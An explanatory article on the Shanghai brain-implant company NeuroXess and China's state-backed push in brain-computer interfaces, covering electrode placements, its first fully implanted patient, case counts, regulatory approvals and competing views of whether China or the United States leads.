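# NeuroXess and China's State-Backed Push in Brain-Computer Interfaces

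## Brain-computer interfaces and the February 2026 reports

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic glove. Researchers have worked on BCIs since at least the early 1970s, and a patient with total paralysis became the first person to receive an implanted one in the late 1990s, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office assessment written for Congress. For most of the time since, implants have been used only in research studies. NeuroXess, a Shanghai company that Tiger Tao founded in 2021, is one of several Chinese start-ups trying to turn them into products with state help. The usual comparison is with Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company in the United States.

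Around 18 February 2026, Eleanor Olcott reported in the Financial Times that a paralysed man with a NeuroXess implant had controlled a computer cursor within five days of his operation. Tao told the newspaper that official backing and keen investors had let him "accelerate the time from the lab to market", a remark quoted in OODA Loop's short digest of the article, *Beijing backs brain implant push to rival Elon Musk’s Neuralink*. A longer summary, Tom's Hardware's *China brain computer interface outfit accelerates to human trials*, reports that China has ten trial programmes for invasive BCIs and that the government hopes to have two or three "world-class" companies by 2030. It also compares the designs of the NeuroXess and Neuralink implants and reports that Neuralink's is faster.

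On 22 February Kate Park of TechCrunch wrote about the industry as a whole, in which state-backed start-ups were moving brain implants from the laboratory towards sale. She mentions NeuroXess as one of several companies. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, lists it with BrainCo, StairMed and Gestala among the main recipients of BCI investment in early 2026. When the two articles appeared, no regulator anywhere had approved an invasive BCI for general use. Three weeks later China's regulator approved one from Neuracle, another Shanghai company, as Scientific American reported in *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*.

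### From an attempted hand movement to a moving cursor

When a person closes a hand, cells in the motor cortex (the strip of brain surface that drives voluntary movement) fire, and the signal travels down the spinal cord and along the nerves of the arm to the muscles. A broken neck can cut that route while leaving the cortex intact. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the intention to move may remain encoded in the cortex even though nothing reaches the muscles.

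Some patients still show this years after their injury. Keith Thomas broke his neck diving into a pool in 2020 and lost movement from the chest down. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026), citing a Guardian report, says that six years later he could feed himself and drink from a cup using brain implants that bypass the spinal injury. The reasoning holds best for damage below the cortex, because a stroke that destroys part of the motor cortex also removes some of the source of the signal.

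NeuroXess and its partners at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai have published a detailed description of the rest of the route. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe laying a thin sheet of electrodes on the brain of an epilepsy patient who already needed monitoring before surgery, and working with that volunteer for 12 days. An electrode is a contact that picks up electrical activity from brain cells, and each separately recorded signal is called a channel. The sheet is a plastic film about 20 micrometres thick, with 256 gold contacts spaced 1.25 millimetres apart in a 16-by-16 grid that covers about four square centimetres.

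A contact on the brain's surface records the summed activity of the patch beneath it, not the activity of single cells. When that patch takes part in a real or imagined movement, the signal grows stronger between roughly 70 and 150 cycles a second, a band neuroscientists call high gamma. The voltages are tiny, so four 64-channel amplifier chips boost them close to the source. The electronics then sample each channel 4,000 times a second.

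Software cleans the recording by dropping contacts with a poor electrical connection, filtering out the 50-hertz mains hum, and subtracting the average of all channels from each one to remove shared noise. It then cuts the recording into slices of a tenth of a second and keeps one number per channel per slice, the strength of the high-gamma band. This reduces about a million samples a second to at most 2,560 numbers a second.

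In this experiment, a cable carried the data out of the patient's head. A fully implanted device has all its electronics and its battery inside the body, with no wire through the skin, so it has to send data by radio. GAO gives Bluetooth and ultra-wideband, a short-range radio standard, as examples. More electrodes produce more data to process and transmit, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the extra load can interfere with real-time decoding and communication between devices.

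The last component is the decoder, the software that infers the intended movement from the recorded signals. It has to be trained separately for each user, on examples where the intention is already known. Another of the team's volunteers, awake during tumour surgery, provided these examples by playing simple video games with a joystick for seven minutes while the system recorded brain signals and game events together. The researchers then disconnected the joystick, and the patient kept playing through brain activity alone, which a neural network decoded.

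A paralysed user cannot supply joystick data, so training has to use imagined movement. The epilepsy patient imagined moving while the screen showed a target, and for the first six days an algorithm helped steer the cursor. From the seventh day the patient controlled it without help, after about half an hour of calibration. For this task the team used a Kalman filter, a statistical method much older than today's neural networks. It keeps a running estimate of the cursor's position and velocity and corrects it with each new slice of brain data. The patient watched the cursor and adjusted when it drifted, and this feedback is one reason performance tends to improve with practice.

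### Four places to record from

Tissue between the electrode and the brain cells weakens and blurs the signal, but each layer a surgeon opens to get closer adds risk. Designers have settled on four main electrode positions, and the companies in this field differ most in which one they choose.

The scalp is the safest place to record from, because a cap or headband for electroencephalography (EEG) needs no operation and is removable. But the signal has to cross the fluid around the brain, the dura (its tough outer membrane), the skull and the skin. *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* gives the resolution of scalp EEG as about 10 millimetres, eight times the spacing of the contacts on the film described above. Head movements and nearby electrical equipment add noise, and the conductive gel dries out. In one test that Xu and colleagues cite, conventional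 wet electrodes failed after five hours. For these reasons, scalp systems mostly handle simple commands, though the same review describes a team that used scalp EEG to control individual robotic fingers in real time.

BrainCo, based in Hangzhou, is the best-known Chinese maker of wearable devices. This category overlaps with consumer gadgets that are not strictly BCIs because they measure the wearer's state but don't send commands to anything. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) describes one example, a three-gram earpiece from EnterTech that reads EEG from the skin to assess stress.

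An epidural implant sits under the skull but outside the dura, so the surgeon doesn't have to expose the brain. The leading example is Neuracle's NEO, which came out of Tsinghua University. Its main unit sits in the skull and its electrodes rest on the dura (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026). The dura weakens the signal, especially at high frequencies, but Xu and colleagues report that enough usable information still gets through for some tasks. Complications can occur even when the dura is left intact. Xu and colleagues list a patient with two epidural implants who had one removed after an infection, while the other kept working.

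NeuroXess makes a subdural implant, which surgeons place by opening the dura and laying electrodes on the brain's surface without piercing it. The contacts sit closer to the cells than NEO's do and can cover more of the cortex than a penetrating array. In an interview published by the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (2025), Tao argued that staying on the surface avoids the tissue damage that Neuralink's approach can cause. He is selling a competing device, but he is right that its electrodes do not enter brain tissue. However, subdural sheets generally need a larger opening in the skull, and in at least one long-term study signal strength fell over time.

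Neuralink pushes fine threads into the brain tissue. Of the four electrode types, only penetrating (or intracortical) electrodes like these reliably record the firing of individual neurons, and research groups have used them for some of the field's best-known results. They also carry the most risk to tissue. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* lists a small chance of infection and tissue damage, possible decay of the materials, and frequent recalibration because the signals shift. That paper is about a rival design, so its authors have some reason to emphasize the drawbacks, but Scientific American also reports that scar tissue can degrade an implant's signals. According to Tom's Hardware, Neuralink denies that scarring is a problem with threads as thin as its own. The company had 21 people in its trial by January 2026.

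In the rival design, a fifth option, surgeons thread the electrodes through a vein in the neck into a blood vessel beside the cortex. In a rare direct test of what an implant adds, *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* compares a blood-vessel implant with scalp EEG in the same person and finds strong movement-related signals and little contamination from the implant. One participant is weak evidence, and most other comparisons between implant positions involve different patients, tasks and laboratories.

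The word "invasive" is a poor guide to how these devices are implanted. Scientific American applies it to NEO, whereas Xu and colleagues would call NEO semi-invasive because its electrodes are inside the skull but outside the brain tissue. They add that the labels do not indicate how severe the surgery is, since some electrodes reach deep into the brain through small holes, while a subdural sheet that does not pierce the brain can require a much larger opening.

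### From a first patient to an insured device

A single patient moved a cursor on the fifth day after surgery. Several steps separate that result from a device that hospitals can order for any eligible patient, and news reports often conflate them.

The first is the exploratory case, in which doctors use a device in one patient for research, often briefly. The 12 days with the epilepsy patient were of this kind. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* (2026) describes a chess game in June 2026 between two men with NeuroXess implants, each in bed in a different city. That game was also exploratory, as far as the public record shows. American companies do similar work in early feasibility studies, which require an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an unapproved device in people. The Texas company Paradromics is testing its speech implant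 in such a study. Work at this stage can establish that a device is able to do something, but not how often it fails or in which patients.

A registration trial usually runs across several hospitals, and its results support an application to sell the device. The American counterpart is a pivotal trial. The journalist Emily Mullin told Science Friday, a US radio programme, that NEO's trials involved about three dozen people.

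In July 2026 NeuroXess said that it had completed 60 clinical trials, according to *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Sixty completed registration trials would be inconsistent with Tao's statement in the same article that the company will now "accelerate multi-center clinical trials and regulatory registration reviews". "Clinical trials" in the company's figure probably means individual procedures or small studies.

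That announcement was prompted by NeuroXess's entry into special review, China's priority procedure for innovative medical devices. Special review speeds up the evaluation but does not grant approval. The FDA's Breakthrough Devices designation can also be mistaken for approval, but GAO states that it does not permit a company to market its device.

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approves devices in China, and the FDA approves them in the United States. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that the NMPA registered NEO on 13 March 2026 and that surgeons at Huashan Hospital first implanted it commercially on 13 July, in a patient who had lost hand function in a car accident ten years before. The approval covers only people with spinal cord injuries who still have some use of the upper arm, so it does not extend to paralysis in general.

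The FDA had not approved any implanted BCI by September 2026, when the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) said the agency was still working towards approving one. The FDA has authorised a worn BCI, however. In April 2021 it authorised an EEG headset that works with a robotic glove to help stroke survivors regain the use of an arm and hand.

China's National Healthcare Security Administration (NHSA), which sets rules for medical prices and public insurance, gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of the device's approval, according to *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026). The code gives hospitals a standard way to charge, but it does not by itself settle whether an insurer will pay, or how much. Medicare, the American public programme for older and some disabled people, also decides coverage, coding and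 payment separately from one another and from FDA approval. It has no active coverage for implanted BCIs, so an American company that won approval now would still have to find someone to pay for the operation.

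## NeuroXess's implant and its first fully implanted patient

NeuroXess has no approved device that hospitals can bill for. Two people started the company, which Yicai Global's *Chinese BCI Startup NeuroXess Hails Breakthrough in Mind Control of Smart Devices* dates to late 2021. Tao Hu, known in English as Tiger Tao, is its chief scientist. According to NeuroXess, he earned a doctorate at Boston University and in 2014 joined the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng Lei, or Phoenix Peng, was chief executive in the early years. Accounts differ on who founded the company. Company statements usually name Tao, Shine's *Shanghai brain-computer interface secures new round of investment* names Peng, and Craft's *NeuroXess*, a directory entry, lists Tao as a co-founder. By July 2026, Qi was also calling Tao chief executive.

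The electrodes grew out of work at Tao's institute, which has a long-standing sensor laboratory. The institute and NeuroXess still publish together. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations at the institute, Huashan Hospital and NeuroXess, and Tao is a co-author. Papers and hospital statements that support the company's claims therefore often come from its partners.

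Tao had two medical uses in mind from the start, as he said in an early funding announcement covered in Yicai Global's *Chinese BCI Startup NeuroXess Bags USD15.2 Million as of Pre-Series A Round*. The device could help surgeons find target areas during brain operations, and it could let paralysed people control robotic arms or exoskeletons. He thought the biggest market might be healthy people. The surgical use proved a practical place to begin, because it gave the company patients who already needed their skulls opened.

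One of them was a 21-year-old woman with epilepsy. In August 2024 a Huashan team laid a 256-channel sheet over the motor area of her brain to monitor a lesion and protect the functions around it, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality. After two weeks of training she could use it to operate ordinary smartphone apps. A second epilepsy patient tested the decoding of Mandarin speech that December. According to SHIO's *BCI technology helps users with mobility and language challenges* (2025), a republished Shanghai Daily article, both had to wear headgear with trailing power and data cables. Each took part for a month before the team disconnected them. NeuroXess promised that its next product would have no cables.

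### The parts of the implant

The new device touches the brain with a mesh of metal and polyimide, a tough plastic common in flexible circuits, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. Qi, citing the company, says the mesh lies under the dura, on the brain's surface.

Some news reports wrongly state that the electrodes are implanted in the brain, including Farrant's *Paralysed man controls devices with his mind*, a Euronews report produced with the Associated Press, and Shah's *Paralysed man controls devices with mind five days after brain chip surgery* (2025). The mistake is serious because it hides the main design difference between this device and Neuralink's.

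Farrant reports 64 electrodes, each 1 per cent of the width of a human hair. That width is hard to believe because it would be less than a micrometre, far narrower than the contacts on surface sheets usually are. The figure may instead describe the thickness of a metal layer.

The implant has 64 channels, a quarter of the number on the sheets that NeuroXess used in its epilepsy patients. Neuralink's implant has over 1,000, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* (2025), a statement from the London hospital trust that runs one site of Neuralink's British trial. NeuroXess probably reduced the number because an implant has to run on a small battery and send its data by radio, while a wired research system can use mains power and a cable. At the research system's sampling rate, 64 channels produce about 256,000 samples a second, compared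 with about a million from 256 channels.

The cut also limits how much of the cortex the sheet can cover, although NeuroXess presents breadth as the strength of its approach. In *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*, a Jiemian News report, Xu contrasts NeuroXess's coverage with Neuralink's depth and precision. At the 1.25-millimetre spacing of the earlier research sheet, an eight-by-eight grid covers only about one square centimetre. The company can cover more of the cortex by spacing the 64 contacts further apart, but the sheet would then capture less detail.

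The rest of the hardware is in the chest. Farrant lists a controller, a battery, an antenna and a processor, all under the skin. A charging pad supplies power through the skin, but a wire must still run inside the body from the head to the chest.

XessOS, the company's operating system, lets the patient control a screen through the implant and can also connect to wheelchairs, robotic limbs, smart-home equipment and humanoid robots. The software predates this implant, since the epilepsy patient of August 2024 also used it.

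NeuroXess calls its system "triple-full", meaning fully implanted, fully wireless and fully functional. The first two terms describe real engineering. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, a penetrating implant that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huashan began testing in March 2025 still relied on a wearable cap for power and signal reception. NeuroXess says its device is the first in China, and the second in the world, to have an internal battery. "Fully functional" is closer to a slogan, and seems to mean that the company has combined several modules in one system.

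### Why the battery is in the chest

The fullest explanation of the design is in 郜's (2025) Xinmin Evening News report, *国内首款全无线脑机接口“上海造”，让瘫痪患者实现意念操控*. Tao told the newspaper that a charging phone can warm by several degrees, or even more than ten, but that a person would go into shock if their brain warmed by more than two.

That overstates the danger, since a fever of 39°C warms the whole brain by roughly two degrees and most people with one do not go into shock. But lasting local heat can injure brain tissue, so engineers try to keep an implant's warming to a degree or two at most. Charging a battery produces heat, which the skin and fat of the chest tolerate better than the cortex does.

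Tao said that Neuralink solved the same problem differently, by leaving the battery in the head and using compression that discards some of the data to keep the implant cooler. He is describing a competitor's product, and heat would not be the only reason to compress, since a thousand channels also produce more data than a small radio can easily send.

Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other disorders, also uses a unit in the chest. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, run a wire under the skin of the neck, and connect it to a pacemaker-like unit below the collarbone. They have done this for decades, so a hospital that offers the treatment already has staff who know most of the NeuroXess procedure. Neuralink, by contrast, needs its own surgical robot to insert its threads.

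Stimulators are only a partial precedent because they send fairly strong pulses out to a handful of contacts. NeuroXess's implant has to carry very faint signals back from 64 contacts, through a neck that bends and turns all day, without losing the signals in noise.

The design also makes the operation bigger. A device that fits entirely in the skull needs surgery at one site, but this one needs an opening in the skull, a pocket in the chest and a tunnel between them. Infection can start at any of the three, and wires under the skin sometimes break or shift. Mao Ying, the president of Huashan Hospital and one of the surgeons, called the procedure a "small operation" (小手术) in the same Xinmin report. He meant small compared with other brain surgery, and he credited navigation equipment accurate to less than a millimetre.

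In return, later repairs to the battery and the electronics beside it should be easier. Rechargeable batteries lose capacity with age, and Tao argued that patients will accept surgery on the chest more readily than a second opening of the skull. If the sheet of electrodes fails, surgeons still have to reopen the skull.

Daily charging is already a constraint. In December 2025 Tao said that two hours of charging supported a day's training, which was then an hour in the morning and an hour in the afternoon. He said the industry's minimum standard is that charging should take no longer than use, which the device only just meets on those figures. The battery may well have had charge left after training, and the patient was asking for longer sessions, but two hours of use is far short of what someone would need to rely on the device all day.

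Tao also claimed that the design fundamentally eliminates infection risks at the physical level, according to the Yicai report *NeuroXess Achieves Milestone With China’s First Battery-Integrated Brain Chip Implant* (Qian, 2025). The design closes one important route for infection, the hole where a cable passes through the skin, but bacteria can still enter during the surgery itself or any later operation to replace the battery.

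### The first patient

The man who received the new device was 28 and had been paralysed below the shoulders for eight years. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public* (2026), an investor blog post based largely on company releases, puts his injury at C3, the third segment of the spinal cord in the neck, which is high enough to affect breathing as well as all four limbs.

Mao and his colleague Chen Liang led the team that operated on him at Huashan on 30 October 2025. He moved from intensive care to a general ward the next day. The team first switched on the implant on the fifth day after surgery. In that session he browsed web pages, clicked on targets and played videos, according to Pandaily's *One of Only Two Worldwide, a First in China* (2025), which carries the company's announcement of 13 December.

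Xu reports that he went on to harder tasks, operating a wheelchair, a robotic arm and a humanoid robot. With an inflatable glove, he could move each of his fingers separately. He won at *Mario Kart* and an online version of *Snake*, and beat Tao at a game of grabbing coins. In China Daily's *NeuroXess eyes mass BCI production with new unit coming online in H2*, Tao's company said that by early 2026 he was using the implant to shop online by himself, pay digitally and write Spring Festival calligraphy.

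Retellings have compressed this timeline. Farrant first says that the patient could operate a wheelchair, play video games and control smart-home devices five days after surgery, then says he could do much the same things at a month and a half. The later date fits the company's announcement, which places the wheelchair and the games in subsequent sessions.

The patient's main reported result was 5.2 bits per second, which he reached after 17 days of training, according to China Daily. This unit measures how much information a user conveys each second, based on speed, accuracy and the number of options. Mao told Yicai that the figure came from standard tests. Pandaily's *Safe, Wireless, and Fully Inside* (2025) describes it as a peak, so his usual rate was probably lower.

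Nexithon Technologies, quoting the company, puts the patient's "decoding accuracy" at 96.1% after more than six months. This figure is less useful than the earlier numbers because it is given without the task it measures. Picking the right target 96% of the time is much more impressive with fifty targets than with two.

Nobody outside the project appears to have tested him. The company built the device, its hospital partner implanted it, and they announced the results at conferences and in press statements. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no journal paper about him. Qian, Liu and colleagues published a paper in *Science Advances* in November 2025, but their participant was a 43-year-old woman whom doctors monitored for epilepsy for 11 days. She had a 256-channel sheet and no implanted battery, so her results provide little evidence of how the new device works in the body.

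The public has a speed, an accuracy figure and some videos for this patient. A paper would matter most for safety. Pandaily reported no infections or device failures about two months after the operation, which is good news, but two months is a very short period for an implant meant to stay in for years. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review of the published evidence on several types of implant, Tu (2026) argues that no single test can establish long-term safety. Tu wants researchers to interpret clinical examinations, scans when a problem arises, device checks and the patient's own outcomes together over time, because each provides different information.

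### What five days measures

Sources differ on when the five days reported in headlines began. The Xinmin reporter, Yicai and the company's announcement all count from the operation, while the Xinhua article that the Shanghai government republished counts from the start of training. If training began when the team switched the implant on, the Xinhua version would put first control at about ten days after surgery. The operation is the more likely starting point because more sources give it, including the company.

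Even so, five days to first control is a weak basis for saying that China is ahead, since Neuralink would lead by that measure. The best comparison is with a man with motor neurone disease, whom UCLH calls Paul, who received a Neuralink implant in London in the same month, October 2025. The next day he moved a cursor with it and went home from hospital. He was Neuralink's first British patient, but the device already had users in North America, and that earlier experience may have helped.

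NeuroXess had also achieved faster results itself. The epilepsy patient of August 2024 was playing table tennis and *Snake* on a screen within two days of her surgery. Her case makes it hard to present day five as an advance in speed, though it doesn't prove that the newer implant is worse, because she was not paralysed and her device had a cable.

The number of days between surgery and control mostly reflects when the doctors chose to begin, because the NeuroXess patient gained control in the first session after his implant was switched on. If the team had switched it on two days after surgery, the headline might have been "two days". A surgeon may have good reasons to wait, such as swelling, pain or caution with a first patient who has a new device in both head and chest, but these have little to do with the quality of the electrodes or the decoder.

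The definition of control also varies, and moving a cursor at all is much easier than using it well. The patient with the Academy of Sciences' penetrating implant, a man who lost all four limbs in an electrical accident, was playing Chinese chess and racing games within three weeks of training, with control similar to that of a laptop touchpad, according to China Daily's *China's BMI tech reaches new heights*. Those three weeks are the time to a higher standard of control than the five-day and one-day figures, so they are more comparable to the 17 days the NeuroXess patient needed to reach his tested speed.

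The early result shows that a man who had not moved his hands for eight years still had a usable movement signal in his cortex, that a surface sheet of 64 contacts could pick it up, and that the radio link worked inside a living person. These were the main things to find out with a first patient.

### Two players and a chessboard

In June 2026, two implanted patients played a demonstration game of Chinese chess, one in Shanghai and the other about 800 kilometres away in Nanchang, as Yicai Global (2026) reported on 11 June. The Wire China names the Shanghai player as Zhang and the Nanchang player as Deng. Deng, a former art teacher who lost the use of his hand in an accident, lifted real pieces with the help of a motorised glove, while Zhang moved pieces on a virtual board.

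Nexithon Technologies identifies the Shanghai player as the 28-year-old first patient, which would make him Zhang. The Nanchang player was 26, and his injury was one segment lower in the neck. Qi reports that a 26-year-old patient, presumably the same man, has also used the system to eat unassisted and draw birthday cards.

Chinese chess does not require much speed. A player indicates a starting point and a destination, and if each can be any of the board's 90 points, a move takes about 13 bits, or two and a half seconds at 5.2 bits per second. A system ten times slower would still be fast enough for a relaxed game. Controlling the glove is harder, because grasping a piece and releasing it in the right place takes several correct commands in a row.

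Jiemian News' *NeuroXess completes remote chess test using brain-computer interface* reports the company's figure for end-to-end delay, under 50 milliseconds. That is too short to include even one of the 100-millisecond slices that Zhou and colleagues used for their cursor experiment. NeuroXess may now use shorter slices, as Qian, Liu and colleagues did for speech, or it may start measuring the delay after the slice ends. A short delay matters a great deal for steering a wheelchair but little for a game in which players take turns and stop to think.

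If Zhang is the first patient, the date means his implant was still working more than seven months after surgery. A second person, in another city, also had a working device, so the result did not depend on one unusually good patient.

In November 2026, a patient identified as Mr Song took part in a demonstration closer to ordinary life. According to Nexithon Technologies, he left a flat, drove a wheelchair through a gate, found a shelf in a shop and paid, all without using his hands, at SimLife, a test site built by NeuroXess. NeuroXess says he completed the entire trip at the first attempt 84% of the time, so about one attempt in six failed. On a real street, the consequences of such a failure would be a wheelchair user's main concern. Song is probably a third person with the implant, since his surname differs from Zhang's and Deng's.

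### Fifty-four cases, then sixty-five

The three identifiable patients are far fewer than the totals usually reported for NeuroXess. The company gave a figure of 54 in December 2025 and 65 by late October 2026, the latter in TechNode's *Brain-computer interface startup NeuroXess raises RMB 700 million in Series B funding* (2026), but the unit counted differs between reports.

| When | Number | What the report calls them | Source |
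|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 54 | "early-stage, exploratory BCI clinical cases" | Xu |
| December 2025 | 54 | "human BCI implantations" | Qian |
| First half of 2026 | More than 50 | "clinical trials" | China Daily |
| July 2026 | 60 | "clinical trials" | Qi |
| October 2026 | 65 | "clinical cases" | TechNode |

These figures almost certainly all come from one running total of individual cases, not full trials. TechCrunch's "over 50 clinical trials", from February 2026, is probably the same count. Xu, whose wording is the most careful of the five, adds that the cases were mainly for research and improving the system.

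The cases that NeuroXess and its partners have described in detail were mostly short: a month for the two epilepsy patients of 2024, 11 or 12 days for the volunteers in the published speech and cursor studies, and part of one operation for the tumour patient who played video games. The company has not published how many of the 65 cases were this short, or whether it counts a session during surgery as a case. Some people may also be counted more than once. Tu found that overlapping patient groups are a general problem in this field and make implants difficult to compare.

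Few of the cases seem to involve paralysis. Build the Simulation's *NeuroXess*, a set of notes on a Wired article, reports Phoenix Peng as saying that the company had implanted six paralysed patients, three of them for decoding Chinese speech. The figure is second-hand and undated, and a little odd, because the speech volunteers described by the company's partners were epilepsy patients who could talk. Even if the figure is correct, the great majority of cases would be people who were in hospital for some other brain condition.

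The totals put an upper limit on the number of fully implanted devices. Yicai's count of 54 included the first full implantation, in October 2025, and the total then rose by 11 in about ten months. NeuroXess therefore had at most 12 patients with the full system by late October 2026, and fewer if some of the 11 were short research cases. The limit would be too low only if the company's total excludes patients in its registration trial, which began in July.

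When NeuroXess announced its 54 cases, only one of its patients had a fully implanted device that they could take home, which is the kind Neuralink counts. The Debrief's *China Advances in BCI Race with 50+ Human Implants* compares more than 50 NeuroXess implants with 12 for Neuralink in September 2025 and 21 people enrolled by early 2026, as though the Chinese company were well ahead.

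## Three views of who is ahead

Implant totals are a poor guide to who leads, and most people who argue about the question rely on other evidence. Some think China is pulling ahead because the state helps its companies. Others think American companies still lead, judging by the devices themselves. A smaller group thinks neither lead matters much until patients get lasting benefits. Nearly everyone who takes a side develops an implant, sells one or wants a government to change its policy.

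### State support is putting China ahead

Tao told the Financial Times that the most important benefit of government support was getting to market sooner. "For us, time is equal to money," he said. A start-up with nothing to sell pays its engineers and hospital partners with investors' money, and it spends more of that money every month it waits for a permit or a committee decision. If officials shorten the wait, the company gets its first patients and human data while it still has cash to act on what it learns.

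Tao depends on the goodwill of the officials he was praising, so he was unlikely to tell a foreign newspaper that they had made no difference. But he said only that official backing saved time, not that it gave him a better implant. Tom's Hardware, citing the same article, gives speeds of 10 bits per second for Neuralink and 5.2 for NeuroXess.

Phoenix Peng, who started NeuroXess with Tao, gives a fuller explanation of China's pace, naming four factors (Park, 2026, *China’s brain-computer interface industry is racing ahead*).

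He put policy first, by which he meant not only money but also government departments working together so that technical standards and payment rules are ready when a device is. Sichuan, Hubei and Zhejiang provinces set prices for BCI procedures before China approved any implant. Work on standards has continued since. In November 2026 the industry ministry announced a new working group to speed up practical use, according to The News International's *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (2026).

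The next factor was the number of patients and the cost of trials. China has many potential participants and research costs less there, so trials can fill faster. Zhao Guoguang, a neurosurgeon and president of Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, makes a similar case in Xinhua's *脑机接口，前景有多广？* (2026). He points to China's many patients with spinal injuries, strokes, Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and to doctors who help design the devices and trials.

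At least one American company, Axoft, has gone to China for trials. *US brain implant company tests in China in apparent first* (Swetlitz and Tong, 2026) reports that Axoft had tested its implant temporarily in 11 people, one of them in Shanghai, and was planning several clinical trials in China. A foreign company's decision to run trials there is better evidence for this factor than a Chinese founder's praise, though Axoft had tested its implant in only one person there.

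Peng also argued that national health insurance brings a device into use sooner once the state has approved it, whereas private insurers in the United States each decide for themselves. This is the weakest step in his argument. NEO, for example, got a billing code quickly, but the code did not require anyone to pay.

His third factor was manufacturing. China makes chips, AI systems and medical hardware, so a company can build and revise prototypes quickly. In Jin's (2026) Yicai report, *脑机接口首张处方在上海开出，全球首例植入手术成功完成*, Neuracle founder Xu Honglai says that Shanghai has chip companies, other biomedical firms and the city's device-testing institute within walking distance, and that this makes each round of development several times more efficient. That is plausible for a product that goes through many rounds of design and testing, but it is a founder's impression, and city officials had helped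 Neuracle bring NEO to market.

State and private investors have both put money into the field, which Peng attributes to the national plans. Park gives the example of a brain science fund of 11.6 billion yuan. She converts this to $165 million, but it is worth about ten times that.

Peng had his own reasons to be optimistic, since a confident story about Chinese BCIs helps a founder raise money. In February 2026 he was running Gestala, a company he had launched a month earlier to build ultrasound devices that need no surgery, and he was about to close its first funding round. His four factors explain why a Chinese company might move quickly, but not whether its implant would be good.

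Tom's Hardware adds a longer-term argument, which is more about wearable devices than implants. Companies can use what they learn from implants to improve devices that don't require surgery. According to this argument, more data in China will lower costs, lower costs will attract more users, and those users will supply more data. If so, a country could start with weaker technology and still take the lead.

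### The same argument as an American warning

The staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study how biotechnology affects national security, take a similar view. In *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published in September 2026, they wrote that China "is emerging as the new global leader in BCIs". Their main evidence is the approval of NEO, which they think proves that China can take an implant from first human tests to approval and payment faster than the United States can.

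The staff contrast this with a scattered American effort, in which at least six federal bodies fund or regulate parts of the field without shared milestones. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main government programme for neurobiology, has fallen by about half in three years. American laboratories are short of research monkeys, and China has historically been the leading supplier. The paper also makes military and data arguments for acting soon. Todd Young, the Republican senator who chairs the commission, told Axios for *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) that China moves such technologies faster than the United States can.

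The staff took most of their recommendations from two earlier commission publications, of April 2025 and January 2026. The commission therefore wanted a national coordination office and simpler FDA rules before China had approved NEO, and it could now use BCIs as a new example. This gave the staff a reason to choose evidence that supported the recommendations, though it doesn't make their diagnosis wrong. They write, for instance, that new neurological treatments take an average of 11.1 years to reach approval and have a 5.9 per cent chance of being approved, but the study they cite is about drugs, which go through a different process from implants. The paper carries a note that its contents are not necessarily the commission's official position.

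The staff describe China as closing a gap and American leadership as being at risk, which implies that the United States is still ahead. Their warning is about the trend, so someone who thinks American implants are better today could accept most of it.

### American companies still lead in the technology

Paradromics, the Texas company testing a speech implant, accepts much of it. In *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.*, an article on its website, the company objects to headlines that treated NEO's approval as proof that China had overtaken the United States.

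One view is that China was first to market because its regulator moved quickly to approve a simpler device, and that its engineers may still be behind. The approved device, NEO, has eight contacts outside the dura and helps a person grasp by driving an air-powered glove. Paradromics argues that full control of a robotic arm needs more data and finer decoding than any implant outside the brain tissue can provide. The company puts penetrating electrodes in a different class because they can record individual neurons.

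The company then lists what American groups have done. BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals, has worked with penetrating electrodes for more than 20 years. In 2025 it published a system that turned signals from 256 of these electrodes into a synthetic voice in real time for a patient with motor neurone disease. Precision Neuroscience, a New York company, had tested a sheet of 1,024 electrodes in 37 patients, and Neuralink had implanted its device in about 20 people.

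When Paradromics wrote its article, the design of Neuralink's pivotal trial was still unsettled. Neuralink announced in late November that the FDA had allowed it to begin the trial and that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies so far, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026).

Paradromics also argues that approval doesn't guarantee access. It puts the cost of the NEO procedure far above the government's set fee for the surgery, and notes that public insurance doesn't cover the device.

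The argument is partly persuasive, because a regulator decides whether a device is safe and useful enough for its stated purpose, and a simple device can pass that test before an ambitious one. But Paradromics made the comparison easier by choosing NEO, which records from far fewer contacts than the other Chinese implants described so far. The article doesn't make a comparison with NeuroXess's implants or any Chinese penetrating device. Two companies on its American list also don't fit the argument. Precision's sheet lies on the surface of the brain, as NeuroXess's does, and Synchron's implant sits in a blood vessel and has only 16 electrodes. If recording from outside the tissue rules out technical leadership, neither company belongs on the list.

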